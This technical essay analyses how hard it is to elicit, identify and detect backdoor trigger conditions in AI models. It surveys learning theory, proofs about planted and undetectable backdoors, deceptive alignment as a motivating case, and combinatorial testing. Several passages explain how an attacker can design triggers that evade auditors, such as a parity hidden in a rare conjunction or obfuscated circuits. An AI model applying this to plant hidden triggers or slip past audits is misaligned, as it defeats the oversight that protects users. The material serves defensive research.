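This rules out any method that builds up the condition one feature at a time, but there is a neat alternative if the labels are reliable. The auditor gives each feature an unknown number, 1 if it belongs to the parity and 0 if it doesn't. Each prompt then provides an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0: the numbers of the features present must add up to 1 if the payload appeared and 0 if it did not. Three prompts might give

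- French and travel, no payload: F + T = 0
- travel and budget, payload: T + B = 1
- French only, payload: F = 1

The last equation gives F = 1, so T = 1 and B = 0, and the rule is "exactly one of French and travel". Solving such a system by substitution is called Gaussian elimination. If there are 100 features, each independently present in half of prompts, 110 random prompts have more than a 99.9% chance of determining every number, however many features the parity includes.

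A few wrong labels can spoil the whole calculation, because it combines the equations with one another. Servedio's survey describes the version of the problem in which every label has a fixed chance of being wrong. The best algorithm it gives takes about 2^(n/log n) steps, and researchers commonly believe that no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.

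Some kinds of unreliability do less damage. Lamerton and Roger's models failed to produce the payload in about 30% of the conversations that met the condition, but if a model never produces it when the condition is not met, every appearance still provides a correct equation. An auditor could discard the other prompts and solve the system from about 110 appearances, which would take a little over 300 prompts. The task is harder if the model sometimes produces the payload by accident, as an ordinary assistant might recommend a suitcase. If the randomness comes from sampling the model's answers, the auditor can send the same prompt several times and average the results, but this will not help if the auditor has misjudged which prompts are about travel.

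### Methods that rely on averages

An auditor is likely to compare how often the payload appears in French prompts, in long prompts, or in French prompts that mention money. Michael Kearns formalised this style of learning as the statistical query model. The learner can choose any property of an input and its label and receive the share of examples with that property, accurate to within a tolerance τ, but it never sees individual examples.

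According to Servedio, Kearns proved that any rule that is efficiently learnable from such averages is also efficiently learnable from individual examples with random label errors, and that no efficient method based on averages can learn parities. The first result makes these methods attractive.

The second result follows from a counting argument. With coin-flip features, any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so no single property can be correlated with many parities at once. At most 1/τ² parities can change the answer to a given query by more than the tolerance τ. For all the others, the learner may receive the same answer as if the labels were random. With a tolerance of 1%, each query can rule out at most 10,000 parities. There are about 75 million parities on five features out of 100, so the learner needs at least 7,500 queries. For parities on ten features,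 it needs more than a billion. These figures don't depend on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard.

A k-junta can be a parity, so no method based on averages can learn all k-juntas quickly either. Chandrasekaran and Klivans cite this as strong evidence that a running time of n raised to some multiple of k is unavoidable for coin-flip features.

They also call these lower bounds "extremely brittle", because they depend on the features being almost exactly balanced. If French and travel each appear in 10% of prompts, independently, the XOR rule holds for 90% of French prompts and only 10% of the others, and an auditor would notice the difference at once. For a parity on k independent features that each appear with probability p, the rule's rate differs by |1 − 2p|^(k−1) between prompts with a given feature and prompts without it. That difference is 64 percentage points for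 three features at p = 10%, but only 0.01 points for five features at p = 45%. Chandrasekaran and Klivans describe earlier work showing that a small random change to each feature's rate will, with high probability, make every relevant feature of a junta detectable on its own.

Their own contribution is an algorithm for features that occur together. When features do, an irrelevant one can correlate with the payload. For example, prompts mentioning euros might trigger the suitcase recommendation more often because they tend to be in French. The algorithm compares prompts with and without a feature only within groups that match on the features directly linked to it. If euros are linked only to French, the auditor would compare French prompts that mention euros with French prompts that don't, and the difference would disappear.

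A pure parity makes a poor backdoor because on balanced features it holds for half of all prompts, so users would see the payload about half the time. A more plausible design adds a parity to a rare conjunction. Suppose the assistant recommends the suitcase when a prompt is in French, is about travel, sets a budget, and has an odd number of five balanced properties, such as an even number of characters or a first letter from the first half of the alphabet. If each of the first three features occurs in 10% of prompts, triggering the backdoor takes about 6,000 random prompts, compared with 3,000 without the parity, so the parity only doubles the search.

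It adds much more to the work of recovering the condition. Elimination would find French, travel and budget, but each of the five balanced properties would appear in half of the triggering prompts and look irrelevant. The auditor would conclude that the condition is a three-part AND that works about half of the time. That would look reasonable, because Lamerton and Roger's 70% shows that real backdoors can behave like that. Repeating a prompt would expose the mistake, because under the hidden parity each prompt either always produces the payload or never does. If the payload appeared at random, the same prompt would produce it only some of the time.

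### What changes when the auditor chooses the prompts

Membership queries remove much of this difficulty. Suppose the auditor has one prompt that triggers the payload and another that does not, and the two differ in 100 features. The auditor starts from the triggering prompt, switches half of the differing features to their values in the other prompt, and tests the result. The new prompt then replaces whichever of the two prompts had the same outcome. The auditor again has one prompt of each kind, but they now differ in only 50 features. After seven tests they differ in a single feature, which must be relevant because changing it alone changes the outcome.

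The search takes about log₂ n tests for n features, so 10,000 features would take 14. To find the next relevant feature, the auditor looks for two prompts that match on all the features found so far but have different outcomes, then repeats the search. When no such pair remains, the auditor tests the 2^k combinations of the k relevant features to fill in the truth table. Bshouty and Costa proved that any method needs on the order of k log n + 2^k queries, and gave a randomised algorithm that comes close to this bound. For three relevant features out of 100, that is roughly 30 queries, ignoring constant factors. Brute force on random examples would have to consider 161,700 sets of three features.

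Parity becomes one of the easiest forms to work out when the auditor can choose the prompts. From any starting prompt, changing one feature changes the outcome exactly when that feature is in the parity, so the auditor can find the whole parity by changing features one at a time. With 100 features this takes 101 queries, however many belong to the parity. A similar procedure works for an AND, but only if the auditor starts from a triggering prompt. If the starting prompt lacks two parts of the condition, no single change will trigger the behaviour.

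Finding that first triggering prompt can be the only difficulty. If a condition requires an exact setting of all n features, only one input triggers it. Every other input gives the answer "no" and rules out only itself. The auditor could need as many as 2^n queries, or about half that on average if the attacker chose the input at random. For 100 features, 2^n is about 10^30. Choosing the queries carefully doesn't help, because every answer is "no" until the auditor finds the trigger.

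Queries are also harder to make with real prompts than the theory assumes. A binary search needs prompts that mix the features of two others in arbitrary combinations, and some combinations are impossible. For example, no prompt can be entirely in French and entirely in English. Rewriting a prompt to remove the budget may change its length or tone. And if the payload appears in only 70% of triggering attempts, a single answer without it may be misleading. Sending each prompt three times reduces the chance of missing the payload to 2.7%.

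### ORs of ANDs

A DNF condition is an OR of ANDs and has the problems of both. Each AND, called a term, is a separate way to trigger the payload, and finding one reveals little about the others.

If every term is short, the auditor can extend elimination. For terms with two features, the auditor treats each pair as a single new feature and learns an OR over the pairs. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, not counting those with NOTs. If a prompt contains French and a budget but produces no payload, the auditor can rule out "French AND budget" as a term, along with every other pair in the prompt. For terms with k features, the time grows as n raised to a multiple of k, where n is the number of features. According to Servedio's survey, a similar bound holds for DNFs with at most k terms of any length, and nobody has improved on it for constant k in four decades. For a DNF with s terms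 of any length and an arbitrary distribution of inputs, the best known algorithm, by Klivans and Servedio, takes about 2^(n^(1/3) log s) steps, ignoring smaller factors.

Learning is faster when each feature is independently true or false with equal probability. Karsten Verbeurgt showed in 1990 that about n^(log(n/ε)) steps are then enough, because long terms rarely hold. A term with 20 features is true of only about one input in a million, so the learner can leave it out and stay within its error allowance. This is sensible for learning an ordinary concept but bad for auditing a model. If the suitcase assistant has one common trigger and one that requires 20 features, the learner would meet the theory's standard for success after finding only the common one.

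Queries also help with monotone DNF. Dana Angluin's algorithm starts with a triggering prompt and removes features one at a time, keeping each removal only if the payload still appears. The remaining features form exactly one term. With (French AND travel) OR (travel AND budget), a French travel prompt with a budget would shrink to one of the two pairs, depending on whether the auditor tried removing French or budget first. The auditor then looks for a triggering prompt that satisfies none of the terms found so far and repeats the process. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and terms, but each round needs a new triggering prompt, so the auditor can't find a rare term until they have a prompt that satisfies it.

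The main result for DNFs that include NOTs is an algorithm Jeffrey Jackson published in 1994. Jackson showed that any DNF with s terms agrees with some parity slightly more often than chance, by a margin of roughly 1/s. Finding that parity from averages over random examples would be infeasible, but membership queries make it possible. The algorithm finds one such parity, gives more weight to the inputs that parity gets wrong, and repeats the process, combining the parities into an accurate predictor. It runs in polynomial time for coin-flip features. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), a survey of quantum approaches to learning, reports that Vitaly Feldman extended this kind of result to any distribution in which the features are independent. It also reports that the only efficient non-quantum algorithms for DNF with coin-flip features use membership queries.

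### Evidence that random examples are not enough

Nobody has proved unconditionally that DNFs are hard to learn from random examples, but researchers have shown that a fast learner would also solve other problems they believe to be hard. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz did this in 2016 with the problem of certifying that a random logical formula has no solution. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) assumes that certain simple functions can generate numbers that no efficient test can tell from random ones. If so, then for any t, there are DNFs with a fixed number of terms that no polynomial-time learner limited to n^t examples can predict to any fixed accuracy better than guessing.

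*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, November 2026) extended this evidence to juntas. The proof uses learning with errors (LWE), the problem of telling slightly inaccurate equations about a secret apart from random numbers. Much of modern cryptography assumes that LWE is hard.

Vardi turns an encryption scheme into a trigger condition. Anyone with the public key can encrypt random bits, and each encrypted message paired with its bit is a labelled example. The rule connecting them is decryption with the secret key, so a learner that could predict the labels would break the encryption. Decryption normally depends on the whole message, which is too many features for the rule to be a small junta. Vardi therefore divides the message into blocks and replaces each block with a table listing what it would contribute to decryption under every possible value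 of the matching part of the key. This makes the input much longer, but for a given key, decryption reads only one entry from each table, so the rule depends on very few of the input's features.

If every algorithm for learning with errors (LWE) takes fully exponential time, Vardi's result rules out any method much faster than brute force for learning juntas on log N of N features, which are conditions that depend only on those log N features. The result applies even to learners that predict the outcome without writing down a rule, so it would also cover an automatic filter trained to recognise triggering prompts. However, the inputs in Vardi's proof are encrypted messages in an unusual format, and the result doesn't apply to coin-flip features. It also doesn't apply to an auditor who can test any input they choose, because such tests (membership queries) can identify juntas of this size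 in polynomial time.

AI systems have recently settled many open questions in this area, so claims about what remains open need a date. In October 2026, for example, an OpenAI model found a faster algorithm that is claimed to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers must take to solve logical formulas. If the result holds, every lower bound that assumes the hypothesis has a false premise, as Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it won't speed up any real search.

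The hardness results for DNFs and juntas described above rest on other assumptions. The refutation does not contradict those assumptions, but they could also fail. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reported hearing in October that AI companies had begun testing whether their newest models could break important cryptographic schemes. As of 7 October 2026, no title under theoretical computer science in *OpenAI Math Collection* concerns learning juntas, DNFs or parities. In November, Vardi still listed the hardness of learning juntas from coin-flip examples as an open question.

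### How the forms compare on the two tasks

An irregular condition, one that no short formula can express, has no pattern for a learner to use. If the rule could assign any outcome to any input, the outcome on one prompt gives no information about the outcome on another. There are 2^(2^n) possible rules on n features, and with this number the formula for m gives a value larger than the number of possible inputs. Such a condition can still be easy to trigger if enough inputs meet it.

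The table compares the forms for 100 independent features that each appear in half of all prompts. The figures for triggering the behaviour correspond to a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, assuming it appears whenever the condition holds.

| Trigger condition | Hard to elicit? | Hard to identify? |
|---|---|---|
| AND of 3 features | No: 23 random prompts | No: about 12 triggering prompts, or one triggering prompt and about 20 queries |
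| AND of 20 features | Yes: about 3 million random prompts | Looks like "never" until a prompt triggers it, then easy |
| One exact input | Yes: up to about 10^30 queries | Looks like "never" until found, then easy |
| OR of 3 features | No: 2 random prompts | No: prompts without the payload rule out the irrelevant features |
| Parity | No: 5 random prompts | Yes from random prompts with label errors; no with reliable labels or with queries |
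| Any rule on k features | At worst, as hard as an AND of k features | From random prompts, yes unless k is small; with queries, only if 2^k is large |
| DNF with many terms | No harder than its most common term | Yes from random prompts; with queries, rare terms can stay hidden |
| Irregular region | Depends only on the activation rate | Yes, even with queries |

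## Proofs about when a planted trigger can be detected

An auditor who has recovered a trigger condition can recognise every input that meets it. A defender who watches inputs as they arrive has the smaller task of judging the current one. Christiano and colleagues devised a game for this task that allows proofs about how well any defender can do.

### The game

The functions in the game output yes or no, so let yes mean that the assistant recommends the suitcase. A clean assistant must sometimes recommend it too, such as when a user asks for a list of well-known brands. Otherwise the recommendation alone would reveal the trigger. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and a function f. A random draw then fixes the trigger x*, and the attacker makes an altered function f* that differs from f on x* and on at most a share ε of inputs. Both functions must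 come from the same class. The defender is given either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

The defender has a full description of the function and can run it on further random inputs. The trigger condition is the set of inputs on which f and f* disagree, so its activation rate is at most ε.

The attacker has to commit to f before seeing the trigger and cannot choose the trigger. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, explains why. An attacker who could choose the trigger would find two functions that agree on most inputs and pick an input on which they differ. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original.

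Christiano and colleagues give an example in which each function in the class answers yes on exactly one input. If the attacker sees x* before choosing f, they can choose an f that answers yes only on x* and an f* that answers yes only on some other random input. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*. In both cases, the defender sees a function that answers yes on one random input, paired with an unrelated random input. No amount of computing can tell the two cases apart, because the attacker has removed a backdoor that was already in f instead of adding one.

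Under the actual rules, the attacker chooses f before the trigger x* is drawn at random, so f almost certainly outputs "no" on x*. The altered function must therefore output "yes" on x*, and the defender wins by flagging any input that produces a "yes".

### The best possible confidence

How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose the class consists of ANDs of the suitcase assistant's three features (budget, French and travel), and consider three prompts that each lack exactly one feature. Adding "budget" to an AND makes it false for the prompt without a budget and doesn't affect the other two. French and travel work the same way, so ANDs can produce all eight combinations of labels on these prompts. No set of four prompts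 allows all sixteen combinations, so the VC dimension is three.

For a class with VC dimension d and a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence the defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". The 1/2 is what a defender gets by guessing. Their proof shows that a defender can always reach 1 − 15dε, and that an attacker can always hold the defender to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or to 1/2, whichever is larger. If d is 100 and ε is one in 100,000, the best confidence lies between 98.5% and 99.95%. If ε is one in 100, the attacker can hold it down to 50.5%.

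The defender predicts what the answer on the suspicious input should be, without using the function's own answer on that input. They draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs, record the function's answers, and give these examples to a prediction method published by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. With m − 1 examples, this method mispredicts the answer on a new random input with probability at most d/m. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the vote differs from the function's actual answer.

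When ε is one in 100,000, each sample contains 20,000 inputs. If the defender has the altered function, there is at most a one-in-five chance that a sample includes any input on which it differs from the original. The other samples are the same as the original function would have produced, so they lead to predictions of the original's answer, and over many rounds these predictions form the majority. The method itself still has an error rate of at most 0.5% per prediction when d is 100. That rate applies only to random inputs, so the proof would fail if the attacker chose the trigger.

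The attacker's best reply uses a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For ANDs, these could be near misses like the three prompts above. The attacker gives each input in the set a probability of up to ε, chooses the original labels at random, and flips the label of whichever input becomes the trigger. The altered labels look just as random as the original ones, so the defender can only guess. A higher VC dimension allows a larger set, so the defender has to guess on more inputs.

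Christiano and colleagues also analyse a strategy without retraining. The defender picks a random function from those that behave much like the one received and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but the researchers consider this strategy more promising in practice, partly because the defender needs to draw only one function.

### What the bound means for each logical form

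Natschläger and Schmitt proved in *Exact VC-Dimension of Boolean Monomials* that ANDs and ORs over n features have a VC dimension of n when n is at least 2. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) gives a VC dimension of n + 1 for systems of parity equations, which hold when several parity conditions are all met.

Nobody knows the exact figure for k-juntas. It is at least 2^k, according to *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020). *Provable Advantage in Quantum PAC Learning* (2023) gives an upper bound of 2^k plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose k of the n features. For a DNF with k terms, *DNF-Net* (2020) gives an upper bound of 2(n + 1)k log(3k), or about 1,900 for three terms and 100 features. Counting the possible formulas gives a tighter bound of 475 for the same example.

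The table applies these results to 100 features. The last column is the highest activation rate at which the 1 − 15dε formula still guarantees 95% confidence.

| Class of functions | VC dimension | Highest activation rate for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule on 3 features | 8 to 25 | 1 in 7,500 |
| AND, or OR | 100 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Systems of parity equations | 101 | 1 in 30,300 |
| DNF with 3 terms | at most 475 | 1 in 142,500 |
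| Any rule on 10 features | 1,024 to 1,067 | about 1 in 320,000 |
| DNF without NOTs, any number of terms | about 10^29 | about 1 in 3 × 10^31 |

AND and parity have almost the same VC dimension, although parity is far harder to learn from random examples when some labels are wrong. The VC dimension measures how many different patterns of answers a class can produce and doesn't account for how long a learner needs to find the right rule. A DNF becomes harder to defend against as it gains terms, because each extra term gives the attacker another place to make a small change.

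The table also shows that a rare trigger condition is hard to set off with random prompts but easier to flag when a triggering input arrives. It is easier to flag because the attacker has had to leave the function's other outputs almost unchanged.

For a real model, however, the class has to include everything the model does, of which the trigger condition is only a small part. According to ARC, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. With seven billion parameters, the formula guarantees better detection than guessing only if the activation rate is below about one in 210 billion. An AND of twelve independent features that each appear in 10% of prompts would be rare enough, but an AND of eleven would not. At this scale, the trigger's logical form affects the bound only by changing the activation rate.

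*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) replaces the random trigger with specific inputs chosen by the attacker, and proves that a defence exists for every task with a bounded VC dimension. Its game also differs in other ways, some of which give the attacker less control, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### Defences that run quickly

The learn-and-vote defence is impractical with the 1994 prediction method, which takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that any efficient learner can replace it. Every class that is efficiently learnable from random examples is therefore efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough. This covers ANDs, ORs, DNFs with short terms, and parities, since the defender gets the labels from the function itself and the samples are small enough to avoid most altered answers. The result gives no fast defence for DNFs with many terms,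 because no known algorithm learns them in polynomial time on arbitrary distributions.

Defence can also be easy where learning is infeasible. With coin-flip features, any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so an attacker restricted to parities cannot change the model's behaviour on only a small fraction of inputs. Christiano and colleagues use the same effect with a class of random functions that no efficient learner can learn. Almost any two of these functions differ on about half of inputs, so the defender can safely accept every input. They call this example somewhat contrived, and decision trees provide a more natural one.

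A decision tree checks one feature at a time, and each result leads either to another check or to a leaf, which holds the answer. Servedio points out that decision trees of polynomial size can express any junta on log n features (a function that depends only on those features), so a fast learner for trees would also have to learn those juntas. If the features are coin flips, a defender can avoid this problem by counting the checks on a suspicious input's path to its leaf and flagging the input if there are too many.

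Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to be right 95% of the time. The defender flags any input that reaches a leaf after 15 or more checks. Each of these leaves receives at most one in 32,768 random inputs, so the defender flags at most about 3% of random inputs, which limits false alarms.

The defence also catches the trigger if ε is below one in 400 million. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after a checks in the original tree and after b checks in the altered one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same pair of leaves. Reaching both leaves fixes the values of at most a + b features, so at least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs do so. That share can be below one in 400 million only if a + b is at least 29, which means one of the two paths has at least 15 checks. A random trigger is unlikely to have such a long path in the original tree, so the long path is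 almost certainly in the altered one. An AND of many features hides a trigger from random tests, but in a decision tree it produces a long path that the defender can see.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function computed its answer. They also describe an obstacle to extending it, which Thomas Read found. The example starts with a formula that holds when the last two of n features are present, and alters it so that it also holds when every feature except the last is present. This changes the output on only one input. Written as a DNF, the altered formula has two terms, and the longer one stands out because random inputs almost never satisfy it. But the same formula can be rewritten in a nested form where random inputs give every logic gate each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. A defender looking for unusual activity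 at the gates would then see nothing, even though the trigger condition is the same. The researchers suggest that a defence might rewrite the formula first.

### Functions with no fast defence

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that software can be obfuscated so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with similar size and the same behaviour. ARC says Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

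The altered circuit in this proof differs from the original only on the trigger. A single exact input is about the simplest possible trigger condition, and a defender with unlimited time would recognise the trigger almost every time, because ε is so small. A defender limited to polynomial time can do only negligibly better than guessing, even when given the full circuit and the trigger. The difficulty comes from how the circuit conceals the condition, not from the condition's logical form.

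It is unknown whether there is an efficient defence for Boolean formulas, which are equivalent to circuits of logarithmic depth. Christiano and colleagues left this question open in 2024. Earlier work had shown, under a cryptographic assumption, that such formulas cannot be learned efficiently.

### Backdoors that cannot be found in the model itself

An auditor who examines a model before release has no suspicious input to test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about this situation in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the classifier approves it.

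The first result applies to any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. An attacker can add a backdoor so that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Black-box testing therefore cannot detect the backdoor. Seeing examples of triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key make new ones.

The second result covers white-box access to certain networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions about the difficulty of lattice problems, no efficient test can tell the resulting network from a clean one, even given all the weights and training data. This backdoor is easier for others to use, because anyone who sees one triggered input and its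 original can trigger it on other inputs.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box undetectability to deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power. Their result has three conditions:

- The first layer is random, stays fixed during training, and compresses n input values into a much smaller number, m.
- The later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs.
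- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Under these conditions, clean and backdoored networks have nearly the same probability distribution. Any detector's advantage is at most √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a network that compresses a million values to 100, this bound is about 1%.

The payload is also unusual because it is a relation between two inputs, rather than the usual yes-or-no condition that one input meets. The key holder can take any input and produce a different one to which the network gives almost the same output. In a small demonstration with clothing images, the network's output for a picture of an ankle boot was much closer to its output for the altered version than to its output for another random picture of a boot. Such a pair could help somebody pass off one item as another.

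Pairs like this also exist in clean networks of the same kind, where nobody can find them efficiently if lattice problems are hard. An auditor with unlimited time could find a pair by exhaustive search, but finding one would not show that anyone had planted it. The two networks differ almost entirely in what the trainer knows. The undetectability does not depend on a cryptographic assumption. If lattice problems turned out to be easy, people without the key could also produce the pairs, but the backdoored network would still look clean.

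### Why an auditor can fail to find a trigger that a defender can flag

The table sets out what each proof assumes. "Full access" means a complete description of the function or model.

| Result | Task | Defender | Attacker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-and-vote | Flag a given input | Full access, unlimited time | Alters a function in a known class at a random trigger | Possible if ε is well below 1/d |
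| Path length in decision trees | Flag a given input | Full access, one run of the tree | The same, with small trees and coin-flip features | Possible if ε is small enough |
| Boolean circuits | Flag a given input | Full access, polynomial time | Obfuscates the circuit; random trigger | Infeasible |
| Backdoor for any model | Detect the backdoor | Queries only, polynomial time | Supplies the finished model | Infeasible |
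| Backdoor for any model | Elicit the payload | Full access, polynomial time | Supplies the finished model | Infeasible |
| Networks with one hidden layer | Detect the backdoor | Full access and training data, polynomial time | Controls the random numbers in training | Infeasible |
| Deep networks with a random first layer | Detect the backdoor | Full access, unlimited time | Controls the random first layer | Impossible beyond a small advantage |

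An auditor can fail to find a trigger that a defender could easily flag, because checking whether an input meets a condition can be much easier than producing one that does. For example, anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of the secret key can sign. If a model's trigger condition is a check of this kind, an auditor with the weights may be able to read the entire condition and still be unable to produce an input that meets it. A defender who receives a triggering input only has to run the check. The suitcase example is the reverse, because an auditor can elicit the payload with one prompt and still know little about the rule.

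Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to hide the check in their first construction from someone reading the model. The model would be harder to read if the attacker obfuscated it, and the result for Boolean circuits shows that even flagging can then become infeasible.

A defender can sometimes neutralise a trigger without recognising it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise and the correct answers vary smoothly from one input to the next. Too much noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes. The method would do little against the suitcase assistant, because its trigger is an ordinary request that survives small changes in wording.

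None of these theorems rules out detection in general. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every possible attacker unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They stress that a detector can still succeed in specific scenarios if it builds in some assumption about the attacker. The cryptographic backdoors require the attacker to control the model or the randomness in its training, and Kaneko argues that triggers taught through poisoned training data lack this cryptographic protection.

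The positive results also depend on assumptions about the attacker. Christiano and colleagues designed their game partly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it sees signs of training and uncooperatively otherwise. ARC thinks ε would probably be small enough in this case for the learn-and-vote theorem to apply, since training would otherwise have corrected the behaviour. But the trigger would depend on the model's reasoning about its situation rather than being drawn at random. The models that the defender trains for the vote could also become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. ARC sees more promise in defences that use information about how the model was trained. In the proof for Boolean circuits, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger.

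## What software failures and fuzzing show about combined conditions

The proofs about planted triggers concern what an attacker could do in principle. Ordinary software also has bugs that appear only when certain conditions coincide, and engineers have studied them for decades. Their records indicate how many conditions usually have to coincide, and their testing methods can satisfy an AND condition without relying on luck.

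### How many conditions a real failure needs

In 1999, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began studying how many conditions have to hold at once before a program fails, starting with 15 years of medical-device recalls. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices gave enough detail to count the conditions. Testers could have found 97% of those faults by trying every pair of settings. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* gives the example of a fault that occurred when the altitude adjustment was zero metres and the flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute.

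Only three of the recalls involved more than two conditions, and the most in any recall was four. According to *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009), the error in the four-condition recall appeared only when a pump had delivered a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) lists these recalls alongside failures from five other kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than a given number of conditions to occur. Researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, but the other failures arose naturally.

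| Conditions | Medical devices | NASA database | Web server | Browser | Network security | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 68 | 42 | 29 | 17 | not reported |
| 2 or fewer | 97 | 93 | 70 | 76 | 62 | 53 |
| 3 or fewer | 99 | 98 | 89 | 95 | 87 | 74 |
| 4 or fewer | 100 | 100 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 89 |
| 5 or fewer | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 or fewer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

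Security flaws can need even fewer conditions. Of 3,045 flaws that let an attacker make a system unavailable, 93% needed one condition and none needed more than three. NIST later studied other systems, including the database MySQL, but *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) still reported no known failure that needed more than six conditions.

How programmers write code explains part of this pattern. Of 7,685 decision points in aircraft software, 74% depended on a single variable and 98% on three or fewer, although one depended on 19. Kacker and Kuhn closely reproduced the failure data with a model that combines a distribution like this one with the share of combinations already tested.

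People also seem to find the failures that need the fewest conditions first, so these get fixed earliest as software is used. A single condition was enough to trigger about two thirds of the failures in the NASA database, which had only tens of testers, and in medical devices, which had hundreds of users. For network software with hundreds of millions of users, the figure was 17%. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo were surprised to find that failures in released products were no harder to trigger than those in software under development. This may be because the medical devices, though released, had few users.

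These are all failures that somebody noticed and managed to explain. If seven independent conditions each hold 10% of the time, they coincide once in ten million runs, and an engineer who saw the resulting failure might never reproduce it. The maximum of six is therefore weak evidence that longer conditions don't exist. On the other hand, some of the longest conditions may really be shorter, because when a browser or server report left it unclear whether a condition mattered, the researchers counted it.

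### Covering every short combination

If no failure needs more than t conditions, a tester can find them all by trying every combination of values for every set of t settings. This is t-way testing, and a set of tests that achieves it is a covering array. Every test covers many combinations at once, so the array can be short. Four prompts are enough to cover every pair of the suitcase assistant's features:

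| Prompt | French | Travel | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so the prompts would set off any AND, OR or XOR of two features. They would miss the three-part AND, because no prompt has all three features. They would also miss a parity trigger that requires an odd number of the three features, because each prompt has either none or two, even though half of all possible prompts would set it off.

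A t-way array will set off any condition that depends on at most t of the listed features, whatever its logical form, as long as the features can be combined freely and the payload appears every time the condition is met. It may miss conditions that depend on more features.

The reduction in tests grows with the number of features. A system with 34 on/off switches has 2^34, or about 1.7 × 10^10, possible settings, but Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report that 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches. *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* (Kuhn, 2016) gives 85 tests for any four. There are 5,984 ways to choose three switches and eight settings for each choice, so the tests must cover 47,872 combinations. Each test covers 5,984 of them, so eight tests would be enough if they never overlapped, but some overlap is unavoidable.

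When each feature appeared in 10% of ordinary prompts, it took 2,995 random tests to have a 95% chance of setting off the three-part AND. A tester who can switch 34 such features on and off needs only 33 tests to be certain of setting off an AND of any three. Most of the gain comes from controlling the features, because even setting each one by coin flip would give a 95% chance of covering every combination of three in about 104 prompts.

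The number of tests needed to cover every combination of t features grows roughly as v^t log n, for n features with v possible values each. Adding more suspected features therefore requires few extra tests, but covering longer combinations soon requires many more. Test suites that engineers design by other methods also cover a smaller share of longer combinations. According to NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples*, a suite for spacecraft control covered 94% of two-way combinations but only 54% of five-way ones.

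Kuhn describes a direct check of the method on software that handles browser events. NIST already had 36,626 tests for it, covering every combination of a limited set of values, and these had exposed 72 failures. A two-way array of 702 tests found 27 of them, and a three-way array of 1,342 tests found no more. A four-way array of 1,818 tests found all 72. A tester who stopped after the three-way array might have concluded from the lack of new failures that none were left.

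The advantage over random testing can be small when failures are common. In a network simulator with about 31 million possible configurations, a four-way array of 752 tests found 14 that caused deadlock, where the network locks up. The same number of random tests found between 10 and 13 on average. Random tests hit a deadlock about once in 60 to 75 attempts, so configurations that caused deadlock can't have been very rare.

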